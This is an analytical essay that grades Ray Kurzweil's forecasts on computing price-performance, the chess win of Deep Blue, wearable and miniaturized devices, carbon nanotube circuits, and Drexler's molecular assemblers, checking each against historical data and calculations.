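Kurzweil marked his forecast for 2009 as correct because of graphics cards. Nvidia's GTX 280 reached a peak of 0.9 trillion calculations per second and cost about $500, and he allowed another $500 for the rest of the computer. A card from ATI reached 2 trillion for a similar price. These are peak speeds, reached only when all of a card's arithmetic units work at once. By his own account, the main processors in business computers usually performed a little over two billion operations per second in sequence. The forecast was therefore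 right for work that splits into thousands of parallel calculations, such as graphics, and far too high for most programs people ran in 2009.

Future and Cosmos compared Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 with Apple's iMac Pro. A version costing more than $10,000 could perform 11 trillion calculations per second, about 1/1,800 of the speed he had forecast for a machine costing about $6,000 after inflation. But the iMac Pro was an expensive way to buy raw speed. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card with a launch price of $999, had a peak speed of about 13 trillion calculations per second. Four of them would have left $2,000 of the budget for the rest of the machine and reached about 54 trillion, still only about 1/370 of the forecast speed.

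### How late the 2019 forecast is

The length of the delay depends on what counts as a calculation. The peak speeds above are for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits. AI chips often use 16, 8 or even 4 bits, because a chip can perform more calculations per second on numbers with fewer bits and neural networks tolerate the rounding errors.

At 32-bit precision, the estimate can start from the forecast that came true, a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2009. The 2019 forecast requires 12.3 more doublings. At 2.46 years per doubling, that takes 30 years, so the forecast would come true in about 2039, twenty years late. The date is 2034 at Epoch AI's fastest rate and 2045 at its slowest. Allowing for inflation makes these dates a little over a year earlier.

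Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090 in 2025 at $1,999, with a peak speed of about 105 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. Adjusted for inflation, $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $7,800 by then, enough for three of these cards and the rest of a computer. That machine would need to be about 64 times faster to match the forecast, which is six doublings and again points to about 2040.

The delay is shorter at low precision. Epoch AI measures AI chips in bit-operations, the number of calculations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on these chips bought an average of 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. A budget of $7,800 would buy about 1.4 million billion 8-bit calculations per second, about a fifteenth of the forecast. Closing that gap would take 3.9 doublings in performance per dollar, or between six and seven years at Epoch AI's latest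 rate, so the forecast would come true in about 2032, thirteen years late. The date would be about 2031 with 4-bit numbers and about 2034 with 16-bit numbers.

These estimates favor Kurzweil, because Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server. But some chips offer much better value than the average. Google's TPU v6e performs about two and a half times as many bit-operations per dollar, which would bring the 8-bit date forward to about 2030. However, Epoch AI's price for that chip is what Google pays to have it made, and an outside buyer would probably pay more.

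Kurzweil never specified how precise the calculations had to be. He reached 20 million billion calculations per second by multiplying his estimates of the number of neurons in the brain, the number of connections per neuron and the number of calculations per second at each connection. This method doesn't require each calculation to be accurate to seven digits, so 8-bit arithmetic is a defensible standard. But Kurzweil used 32-bit speeds when he judged his own forecast for 2009. Anyone who grades 2009 at 32 bits and 2032 at 8 bits counts a fourfold reduction in the bits used for each number as part of the growth in computing power.

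### Why the trend lasted

Although the growth was slower than Kurzweil expected, it continued for decades. One reason is that many kinds of improvement raise price-performance. Engineers can make transistors smaller, run them faster, put more processors on a chip, design circuits for one kind of task or represent numbers with fewer bits. When one of these methods stops yielding gains, progress on the others can keep price-performance growing. This helped the 2009 forecast, because graphics cards supplied speed that ordinary processors did not, and Kurzweil received credit without having to predict which kind of chip would supply it. Forecasting the clock speed of a particular type of processor would have required more luck.

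Data on other technologies suggest that this is common. Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in some cost trends, but the breaks were too small or too rare to make extrapolation useless. Their method used only the costs, with no information about why they had changed.

Demand for chips was also large, and new sources of it kept appearing. Gamers paid for faster graphics processors long before AI companies wanted them, and Kurzweil counted 33.5 million PlayStation 3 consoles sold. AI then brought in far more money. Spending on AI chips rose from just under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Sales on that scale pay for the design of the next chip and the factories that make it.

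The semiconductor industry also planned the trend. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials, testing equipment and design software at about the same time, and different companies make them. In the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing roadmaps of what each generation would require and when. Companies from Europe and Asia later joined, and the international version continued until 2016. A supplier that fell behind the roadmap risked losing its customers, so each firm had reason to treat the forecast as a deadline. Moore's law was therefore partly a target that companies worked to meet, and anyone who extrapolated it relied on their plans as well as on past data.

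### Why growth fell short of Kurzweil's rate

Part of the shortfall has a physical cause. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The power a transistor uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V its voltage and f the frequency at which it switches. If its dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor k, C falls by k, V² falls by k² and f can rise by k. Power per transistor then falls by k², and since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip runs faster without getting hotter. This is Dennard scaling, and for about thirty years it gave chip designers more transistors and higher speeds together.

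Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s. Transistors had become so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further made the leakage worse. If voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink by a factor of k in length and width and speed up as before, power per transistor no longer falls, and the heat from each square millimetre rises by a factor of k². Designers responded by keeping clock speeds nearly constant and adding more parallel processors. The ordinary processors that Kurzweil described in 2010 ran at a little over two billion cycles per second, and the iMac Pro of 2019 ran at 3.2 billion. Over the same period he expected price-performance to grow 5,000-fold.

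Kurzweil could not have seen from price data before 1999 that Dennard scaling would be ending as the period of his 2019 forecast approached. His law of accelerating returns did not help him foresee the slowdown either. Designers did find a new approach in parallel chips, as the law implied, but the growth of graphics processors after 2006 continued at a lower rate than Kurzweil had measured before 2001.

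The other part of the shortfall comes from Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve, which rested on only 49 machines from across a century. The curve had some support, as Farmer and Lafond cite other long-run studies that also found growth faster than exponential. But extending such a curve requires estimating both the growth rate and how fast it is changing. The effect of an error in a constant rate grows in proportion to the number of years ahead, while the effect of an error in the rate's acceleration grows roughly with the square of that number. With few data points in each decade, a slight misjudgement of the curve could turn a doubling time of a year or more into one of ten months.

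Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts became more accurate when they used more years of past data, up to sixteen, as expected if each technology's rate stayed about the same. If rates had usually accelerated, older data would have made the forecasts too low. Their simpler assumption of a constant rate would have given Kurzweil better forecasts for the years after 1999. With his later estimate of one doubling every sixteen months, he would have forecast a 180-fold gain between 2009 and 2019, which is still about ten times too high for graphics processors but far closer than 5,000-fold.

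### The rise in memory prices in 2026

In 2010, Kurzweil wrote that war, peace, prosperity and recession had not disturbed these trends. In 2026, however, memory chips and the devices that contain them became more expensive.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of memory fell by an average of 36 percent a year, but yearly shocks were large, and their figures imply that it should rise in about one year in eight. A single rise does not end the trend, but in their model the effect of a shock lasts. If memory prices doubled in one year and then fell again at the old rate, they would stay about two and a half years behind the earlier trend.

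### In what sense the hardware forecasts held

Kurzweil was right that the amount of computing a dollar buys would grow roughly exponentially, and that this growth would outlast the methods engineers were using when he wrote. His forecast for 2009 was also close, at least for graphics cards. But he forecast twelve doublings in computing per dollar over the following ten years, and graphics cards improved by only about four.

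Some of his other forecasts for 2019 may have failed because computing was more expensive than he expected. A device that needed as much cheap computing as he predicted would have been late even if every possible customer had wanted one, so we can't infer anything about adoption from its absence. In 2009, the computing power he expected was available for about the price he expected, so price does not explain why people still typed their letters and went without display glasses.

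## The chess forecast: when more computing meant more skill

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, as Kurzweil had forecast. Kurzweil could extend his forecasts from the price of computing to skill at chess because chess programmers already knew roughly how much stronger a program became on faster hardware.

### What Kurzweil forecast

Sources give different dates for the forecast. In his 2010 review, Kurzweil says that *The Age of Intelligent Machines* predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 book review in The Christian Science Monitor, gives the same year. But in *Chronology*, the timeline from the 1990 book, the entry for 2000 reads "The world chess champion is a computer." Kennedy, in *Best futurists ever*, quotes another passage from the book, where Kurzweil expected a computer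 champion "before the end of the century".

Deep Blue won early enough to meet all three deadlines, so the choice of date affects only how precise the forecast looks. The choice of event matters more, because Deep Blue won a match but Kasparov kept the title, so the timeline entry never literally came true. If the forecast meant that a computer would be the strongest player, it came true later. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected score against each other. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the highest machine rating first passed the highest human one in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 against Kasparov's record of 2851.

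### From positions searched to rating points

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each final position with an evaluation function, which estimates which side is ahead and by how much. It then works backward from these scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move. The mathematician Claude Shannon outlined this design in 1949. Programmers measure the depth in plies, and a ply is one move by one player.

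Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions. Programs limit the growth with alpha-beta pruning: once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it skips the other replies to that move. Even so, four more plies mean about a thousand times as many positions, as Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips. The fourth root of 1,000 is 5.6, so each ply costs about six times as much computing as the one before, and a machine that is S times faster can search deeper by

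log S / log 6 plies

Deep Blue's records roughly match this. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches against Kasparov. In three minutes that is about 23 billion positions, enough to search 13 plies if each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six. The measured depth was 12.2 plies, after the designers gave up about two plies of uniform search to follow forcing sequences much further.

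To turn depth into strength, programmers used a rule of thumb that each ply added about 200 rating points. The expected score of a player who is rated D points above the opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a 200-point advantage is worth about 76 percent of the points. A chart in Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* plots ratings against search depth for Belle, an earlier machine, at four to eight plies, and then for its successors, with a target zone for Deep Blue.

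The history of computer chess gives a rough check. In *Robot*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) charted a rise from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That growth equals nine more plies of search, or about 210 points per ply. But Moravec also credited better ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions, so search alone must have added less than that. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources for the ratings.

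### How the date could follow from the trend

Kurzweil later said he had based his forecast on how many moves ahead a program must look to play like a champion. A rough version of that calculation is possible with figures from his timeline, which has computing per unit of cost doubling every 18 to 24 months. The sixfold gain needed to search one ply deeper is 2.6 doublings, so at constant cost a machine gains one ply every four to five years, or 40 to 50 rating points a year. In 1986 the leading machine, HiTech, searched 200,000 positions per second and played at senior master level, which starts at 2400 on the US scale. The champion was about 400 points higher. At 40 to 50 points a year, a machine would catch up between 1994 and 1996.

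Others expected a computer champion sooner. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, predicted one within four years. The item was named after a machine that students at Carnegie Mellon University had built. In 1988, that machine became the first to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), by Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, described it in *Scientific American*, which introduced the article by asking whether Kasparov would be next to lose. The builders had begun working with IBM and promised a new version for 1992. Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, recounted that Kasparov conceded it might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

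The 200-point rule made the forecast of 1992 look reasonable. Deep Thought searched about 750,000 positions per second and had a rating of 2552. Kasparov's rating was about 2815 by the time he played Deep Blue, 263 points higher, which is equivalent to 1.3 plies of search depth under the rule. A machine ten times as fast as Deep Thought, searching about 8 million positions per second, should therefore have been his equal.

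No such challenge took place in 1992. The team built an intermediate machine, Deep Thought 2, while Hsu designed a chip that could evaluate positions as well as generate moves. The chip took three years. The first chips arrived in September 1995 with faults, and a corrected version followed in January 1996, a month before Kasparov first played Deep Blue. No one could have predicted from a trend in computing speed how long one engineer would need to finish one chip. Kurzweil's later date left room for such delays.

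### Deep Blue's result against the rule

The 1997 machine had 480 chess chips and, by Hsu's figure, sustained 200 million positions per second. Starting from Deep Thought, the rule gives

200,000,000 / 750,000 ≈ 267 times the speed

log 267 / log 6 ≈ 3.1 plies

2552 + 3.1 × 200 ≈ 3170

A player rated 3170 should score about 88 percent against Kasparov, or 5.3 points in six games, but Deep Blue scored 3.5. The gap was similar in its other encounters with Kasparov once the machines became much faster.

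| Machine | Positions per second | Rating by the 200-point rule | Score against Kasparov | Rating implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, six processors, 1989 | 2 million | 2660 | 0–2 | – |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 50–100 million | 3020–3100 | 2–4 | about 2700 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 3170 | 3.5–2.5 | about 2875 |

The ratings in the last column assume Kasparov was rated 2815 in both years. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the 1989 speed as more than two million positions per second. The 1989 score was zero, which does not yield a rating. Using Deep Blue's measured average of 126 million positions per second lowers the rule's figure for 1997 only to about 3120.

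Some of the gap may be chance. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, and Hsu warned against taking the rating of 2875 too seriously after so few games. The calculation also mixes scales, because Deep Thought's 2552 came from the US Chess Federation, whose ratings tended to run higher than international ones. Neither problem seems large enough to remove a 300-point gap. Levy (1997) compared old predictions with extrapolations from speed and from yearly gains in strength, and concluded that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

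Diminishing returns are a likely reason for the rest. An extra ply helps only if it leads the program to choose a better move, which probably happens less often when the program already sees far ahead. The Belle results on Hsu's chart stop at eight plies and Deep Blue searched twelve, so applying the rule to Deep Blue meant extending it well beyond those results.

A rating is also a single number meant to hold against every opponent, and chess machines did not fit that assumption well. Against commercial programs on ordinary PCs, Hsu's chips won 95 percent of the points in 40 games, a rating advantage of 300 to 500 points. Hsu dismissed the figure because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same weaknesses in the PC programs. Strong human players could also exploit weaknesses in machines. In 1984 David Levy, an International Master, beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0, although the two were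 of comparable strength. In their 1996 match, Kasparov and Deep Blue were level after four games, but Kasparov found the machine's weak points and won the last two easily.

Kurzweil's forecast came true even though the rule behind such forecasts was too optimistic. By the rule, 8 million positions per second should have been enough, but Deep Blue won with 25 times that speed. It was also a thousand times as fast as HiTech. At the doubling times in Kurzweil's timeline, a thousandfold gain at constant cost takes 15 to 20 years, which would put a machine of Deep Blue's speed between 2001 and 2006. The extra plies added fewer points than the rule predicted, and IBM made up the difference by spending more. It designed chips for chess alone and put hundreds of them in one supercomputer, which reached that speed in 1997.

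### How much came from software

Better programming can substitute for a great deal of hardware. In quiescence search, for example, the program follows captures until the position settles instead of stopping in the middle of an exchange. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, this was worth four extra plies of ordinary search. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, whereas four extra plies multiply it by about a thousand.

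Deep Blue's designers made a similar choice between the two matches. Campbell and colleagues could have made the machine two to four times faster with more work on its software, but they decided its search was good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. The number of features it recognized rose from about 6,400 to over 8,000, and many of the new ones were responses to mistakes in the 1996 games. Search speed roughly doubled, which is worth less than 80 points by the rule, but the rating implied by the match scores rose by about 180. Two six-game matches are too few to show exactly how much of that gain came from the new evaluation function.

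Deep Fritz is a better test because it ran on much slower hardware than Deep Blue. In 2002 it drew an eight-game match with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title two years earlier. In a hostile forum post, *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess*, Tueschen (2003) quotes Kurzweil's explanation that Deep Fritz had about 1.3 percent of Deep Blue's computing power but played at about the same level because it was better at choosing which lines to skip. Kurzweil's hardware figure is close to the publisher's. Lejeune's *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002* reproduces a message from the publisher that puts Deep Fritz at 3.5 million positions per second on eight processors, or 1.75 percent of Deep Blue's speed.

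By the 200-point rule, a machine that slow should have been about 450 points weaker than Deep Blue. Kramnik had the computer at his training camp before the match so he could look for weaknesses. While preparing, he used Fritz on a laptop to analyze the Deep Blue games and was surprised to find that Fritz played better than Deep Blue had.

Better pruning accounts for only part of the 450 points. If the rule overstates the value of speed at great depths, Deep Blue's extra speed was worth less than 450 points. The two machines also did different amounts of work per position, since Deep Blue's chips did what would take an ordinary processor up to 40,000 instructions. Still, a forecaster who tracked only positions per second would have expected a desktop program to reach the champion's level much later than it did.

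In the passage that Tueschen quotes, Kurzweil went back to the hardware trend and expected a program like Deep Fritz to reach 200 million positions per second in six years. Starting from 1.3 percent of that speed, this takes 6.3 doublings, or one every eleven and a half months, close to the one-year doubling time he was using then. With the doubling time of 18 to 24 months in his 1990 timeline, it would take nine to twelve years. Desktop programs did not need that speed to win decisive matches against leading players in 2005 and 2006, the second against Kramnik.

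Ratings kept rising afterward. The best machine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list went from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in 2020, about 47 points a year, compared with 46 in Moravec's figures for 1956 to 1997. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because the Swedish list rates programs largely on games against each other. If searching deeper was yielding smaller gains, though, better software must have made up much of the difference to maintain that pace. The ratings trend already includes programmers' contributions, so it is more reliable than the rule that converts speed into ratings.

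### Why chess was an easy case

Chess was easier for Kurzweil to forecast than most other skills. Programmers had a method that played better whenever they gave it more computing, and they knew roughly how much better. Tournament results provided a public measure of progress on the same scale for people and machines. The best human rating, which programs had to beat, also rose far more slowly than the programs' ratings.

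The forecast also needed only one machine. A sponsor willing to pay could get the computing power before it became cheap, and IBM had good reason to pay. According to Hsu's slides, the rematch brought billions of advertising impressions, and IBM's share price rose the next day. Nobody had to buy Deep Blue, learn to use it or prefer it to a human opponent. Hsu's next forecast did depend on a consumer product, a chess chip that he was starting a company to make in 1999. He thought the chip could let a desktop computer beat the world champion in a formal match as early as 2000. Desktop programs took about five years longer, and they ran on ordinary processors.

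Even in other board games, faster hardware did not have the same effect. Hsu thought Go might remain well beyond computers in the near future, although the same chips and search methods were available for it. Go has far more legal moves in each position, and programmers had no good way to score an unfinished game. A computer first beat one of the world's top Go players in a match in 2016, after researchers trained neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

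Kurzweil's 1990 timeline reflects this difference in how much evidence he had. He named a single year for chess, where he could connect computing to skill, but gave a fifty-year range, 2020 to 2070, for a computer that passes the Turing test.

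## Shrinking hardware and the forecasts of nanotechnology

Kurzweil could predict chess skill from computer speed because programmers had measured how one affected the other. He based his nanotechnology forecasts on a different curve, the shrinking size of parts. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that electronic and mechanical technologies were both shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, and that at this rate most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. Chip makers have not kept up that pace. The larger problem is that the curve measures how finely manufacturers can pattern a surface, while Kurzweil used it to predict when machines would build things out of molecules.

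### What the rate implies

At a factor of 5.6 per decade, lengths halve about every four years. This is almost exactly Moore's law restated as a length. To fit twice as many components into the same area, chip designers have to cut each dimension to √(1/2), or 0.71, of its former size, as an article in Communications of the ACM explains. If they do this every two years, they make five cuts in a decade:

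(√2)⁵ ≈ 5.7

Starting in 1999, when *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out, Kurzweil's rate implies that lengths would shrink by

5.6² ≈ 31 times by 2019

5.6³ ≈ 176 times by 2029

To check the figure for 2019, the table compares Intel's leading manufacturing process of 1999 with the one Intel was bringing into volume production in 2019. A nanometer (nm) is a billionth of a meter, and a gate is the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off.

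| Measurement | 1999 | 2019 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the chip generation | 180 nm | 10 nm | 18-fold |
| Distance from one gate to the next | 480 nm | 54 nm | 9-fold |
| Distance from one wire to the next, at the closest | 500 nm | 36 nm | 14-fold |
| Side of a memory cell (square root of its area) | 2,360 nm | 177 nm | 13-fold |
| Kurzweil's rate | – | – | 31-fold |

The real dimensions shrank less than half as much as Kurzweil's rate requires, but the numbers in the generations' names shrank faster. Until the 1990s, the number roughly matched a length on the chip, usually the gate length. Manufacturers kept multiplying that number by about 0.7 with each generation, even after the transistors had stopped shrinking that fast. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, called its rival to Intel's 10 nm process "7 nm", although its gates and wires were slightly farther apart than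 Intel's. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its own process "Intel 7". Going from 180 to 7 is a 26-fold reduction, so Kurzweil's rate looks nearly right when checked against the names.

The gap has since widened. TSMC began volume production of its "2 nm" generation in late 2025. A 2021 industry roadmap projected that the gates in such chips would be about 45 nm apart, whereas Kurzweil's rate implies about 5 nm by 2025. For 2029 it implies less than 3 nm, or about five repeats of silicon's crystal pattern, a space that would have to hold a gate, its insulation and an electrical contact.

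A forecast of total computing power can still come true despite such a slowdown, because designers have other ways to raise it. Kurzweil also forecast particular devices and parts, and those forecasts could not come true just because computing power rose in other ways.

### Portable and wearable computers

Kurzweil's forecast that portable computers would be dramatically thinner and lighter by 2009 came true. He compared a typical IBM laptop of the late 1990s, which weighed 7.1 pounds, with a 2010 MacBook Air, which weighed 2.3. In the third quarter of 2008, laptops outsold desktop computers worldwide for the first time.

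Laptops then stopped getting much lighter. The 13-inch MacBook Air weighed 2.9 pounds in 2010 and 2.7 pounds in 2025. Its chips shrank a great deal in those years, but most of a laptop's weight is in its screen, keyboard, battery and case. The screen and keyboard have to suit human eyes and hands.

Kurzweil also forecast that by 2009 computers would be common in clothing and in jewelry such as watches, rings and earrings. His evidence in 2010 included a running shoe with a processor that adjusted its firmness and a snowboarding jacket with iPod controls in the sleeve. These were real products, but few people wore them. In a February 2005 talk he had gone further, saying that computers would "disappear" into clothes and surroundings by 2010. The science journalist John Rennie pointed out in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that if smartphones count as computers that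 have disappeared, this had already happened when Kurzweil spoke. BlackBerry and Treo phones had been on sale since 2002.

By 2025, companies were selling hundreds of millions of smartwatches, fitness bands and wireless earbuds a year, and the Finnish company Oura had sold more than five million rings that track sleep and heart rate. The forecast was about right for watches, though roughly a decade early, but not for earrings or clothes. Google and Levi's released a denim jacket with a touch-sensitive cuff in 2017, and Google stopped supporting it in 2023. The electronics already fit in the cuff, so shrinking them further would not have helped much. People can wear the same watch every day, but they wash their jackets and change them with the weather.

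Kurzweil also forecast that in 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked by a "body LAN", or local network. He rated this forecast essentially correct. He came close to a dozen by counting a phone, a camera, an iPod and a headset along with the computer and printer on a nearby desk, and he expected chips with several processor cores to raise the number. Rennie asked how many of these devices were networked in any sense, beyond a phone and its wireless earpiece.

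By 2025, a phone, a watch and a pair of earbuds often did form such a network, but most people still carried only a few devices. This was partly because cameras, music players and satellite navigation had become small enough to fit inside a phone, so people stopped carrying them separately. Apple discontinued the iPod in 2022. Since smaller parts can lead people to carry either more devices or fewer, the trend in size does not determine the number.

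### Cables, stacked chips and disks

In his forecast for 2009, Kurzweil wrote that cables "are disappearing", and he marked this as correct because he had not said they would be gone. Wireless mice, headsets and printers were already in wide use. By 2026, people used far fewer cables for headphones and mice, but still used them to charge most devices and connect most large screens. The European Union made one type of charging socket, USB-C, compulsory for new phones in December 2024 and for new laptops in April 2026. One of Nvidia's data center racks from 2024 links 72 AI processors with more than 5,000 copper cables. A wire can carry much more data and power than a short-range radio link, so cables have survived wherever a device needs a lot of either.

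Three-dimensional chips arrived later than forecast. Kurzweil had said they would be common by 2009, and in 2010 he pointed to image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors that used stacked layers. Rennie called three-dimensional chips a niche product and cited a 2008 market survey's forecast that they would reach about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 but only 6 percent of the rest of the semiconductor market. The technology did catch on first in memory. Samsung began mass-producing flash memory with 24 layers of cells in 2013, and by 2025 manufacturers were selling flash with more than 300. AI processors also rely on stacks of memory chips.

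Most processors still have only one layer of transistors, although some have a memory chip stacked on top. Heat escapes slowly from the middle of a stack, and making a second layer of silicon transistors usually requires temperatures that would damage the first. Kurzweil's forecast was some years early for memory and is still premature for the circuits that do the computing.

Kurzweil was right that personal devices would stop using rotating disks. He forecast that most personal computers would have no moving parts by 2009, which was true of music players and phones but not yet of most laptops. He also forecast that electronic devices would fully replace rotating memories by 2019, but manufacturers shipped roughly 300 million hard disks that year. The volunteers who graded the 2019 forecasts disagreed about this one more than about almost any other, perhaps because some took "fully" less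 literally than others.

By 2025 nearly all new laptops used flash memory, but data centers still kept most of their data on hard disks, because disk storage cost several times less per terabyte. The cost of disk storage had also been falling exponentially, and in Farmer and Lafond's data it fell even faster than the cost of memory chips. An exponentially improving technology may not replace one that improves just as quickly, so a forecaster needs both curves to predict when the replacement will happen.

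### Nanotube circuits

A carbon nanotube is a cylinder of carbon atoms about a nanometer wide, and some nanotubes can act as the switching part of a transistor. Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 three-dimensional lattices of nanotubes would be a prevalent form of computing circuit. He told the House committee in 2003 that this idea had been considered radical in 1999, but that dozens of advances had since made it mainstream. He estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as the human brain.

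Interest in carbon nanotubes was already cooling. IBM and Delft University had each built nanotube transistors in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Carbon Nanotube Computer Hints at Future Beyond Silicon Semiconductors*, and several large chip companies had begun to investigate the material. But researchers trying to make circuits ran into problems that looked too hard to solve, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How We'll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*. Many of them switched to graphene, a flat sheet of carbon atoms, when measurements of it appeared in 2004.

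Work on nanotubes continued at a few universities. In 2013, a Stanford group built a simple computer from them, but its smallest transistors measured about eight micrometers, nearly 300 times the size of the 28-nanometer features on commercial chips at the time. The group later built a prototype much closer to what Kurzweil had described. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three dimensional* reports that it had more than two million nanotube transistors and more than a million memory cells, in layers on top of an ordinary silicon circuit.

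In 2019, the year of the forecast, Max Shulaker's team at MIT made a processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, while an iPhone's main chip had 8.5 billion silicon ones. The nanotube chips could not yet compete with silicon on size or speed, according to Science News Explores' *Computer chips from carbon nanotubes, not silicon, mark a milestone*. Future Timeline's *Carbon nanotube transistors make the leap from lab to factory floor* (2020) describes how researchers made nanotube transistors in commercial plants that year with the equipment used for silicon. In 2024 a group at Peking University reported an AI chip with 3,000 nanotube transistors. Nanotube processors were still laboratory devices in 2025.

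The main difficulty was making the nanotubes uniform. They clump together when engineers spread them on a wafer, and Shulaker's team had to use vibrations to remove the clumps. In an ordinary batch, about a third of the tubes conduct like a metal, so a transistor made with one won't switch off properly. Even if only one tube in 10,000 is metallic, a chip with a billion tubes contains 100,000 metallic ones. Progress on this problem depended on chemistry and had no known link to the trend in computing power.

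Silicon also lasted longer than Kurzweil expected, because engineers found better shapes for the transistor. In 2003 he listed several other possible successors to silicon, including stacked silicon chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing. His law of accelerating returns requires only that one of the candidates works, but his forecast for 2019 depended on nanotubes.

### From small parts to molecular machines

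In his testimony, Kurzweil used "nanotechnology" in two senses. The first covers any technology whose key features measure less than about 100 nm, a threshold he noted electronics had already passed. The second is the ability to build objects by assembling molecules according to a design. The benefits he promised for the 2020s, such as making almost any product for pennies a pound, depend on that ability.

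At Kurzweil's rate, most technology would not shrink below 100 nm by the 2020s, even in the first sense. The rate implies a 44-fold reduction between 2003 and 2025, so a part had to measure less than 4.4 micrometers in 2003 to be below 100 nm by 2025. Chips and some microscopic sensors met that condition, but ordinary gears, valves and motors were far too large.

The second sense of "nanotechnology" comes from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who described molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). An assembler would position reactive molecules so that they bonded where the design required. Kurzweil told Congress that by 2003 the consensus was that this kind of assembly was feasible, with its most dramatic uses a couple of decades away.

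In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous machines built atom by atom, with onboard computers, but that the technology would not yet be practical. He marked this as partly correct, citing chips with 30 nm features and including a picture of an IBM logic circuit that measured 12 by 17 nm. In the circuit, carbon monoxide molecules on a metal surface toppled one another like dominoes. It was far smaller than any commercial circuit, but it could not build anything, and researchers had to put the molecules back one at a time after each run.

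Kurzweil's best-known forecast in this field is that billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, will travel through the bloodstream. He told the committee that they would be feasible within 30 years, "based on miniaturization and cost reduction trends". They would scan the brain from inside, repair DNA and attack pathogens. He cited designs by the researcher Robert Freitas for artificial red blood cells that would let a person sprint for 15 minutes without taking a breath.

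A red blood cell is about 7.5 micrometers across. Thirty years at Kurzweil's rate is a 176-fold reduction in width, so the forecast amounts to shrinking every part of a 1.3-millimeter robot in proportion. The parts would not keep working in the same way. A battery's volume and the energy it could store would both fall by a factor of 176³, or more than five million. Water's viscosity would impede a machine that small much more, and collisions with water molecules would keep knocking it off course.

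### Drexler's case and Smalley's objections

Drexler's main evidence that assemblers are possible came from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and join amino acids into proteins in the specified order. He argued that engineers could eventually build other molecular machines that worked with stronger materials, such as diamond, and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he calculated how they might perform.

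One concern was that heat would shake an assembler's arm too much for it to place a molecule accurately. For an arm that acts like a spring, the typical displacement is

σ = √(k_B T / s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and s the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter gives about 0.02 nm, much less than the 0.15 nm between neighboring atoms in diamond. A stiff enough arm could therefore aim at a single atom. The formula does not show how to build the arm or whether the molecules will react as intended when they meet.

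Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a spherical form of carbon. In a 2001 article, Smalley calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms per second would need about 19 million years to make an ounce of material:

6 × 10²³ atoms / 10⁹ atoms per second = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds

Assemblers would therefore be useful only in vast numbers, so in the original scheme they would have to copy themselves.

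Smalley then argued that assemblers could not work at all, for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves the atoms that bond and others around them, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them all, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit into a space about a nanometer across. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off when the assembler tried to put it down.

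Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, and ordinary chemical forces would make them react, much as they do in enzymes and ribosomes. He could also cite a 1999 experiment in which researchers used a microscope tip to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a chosen iron atom.

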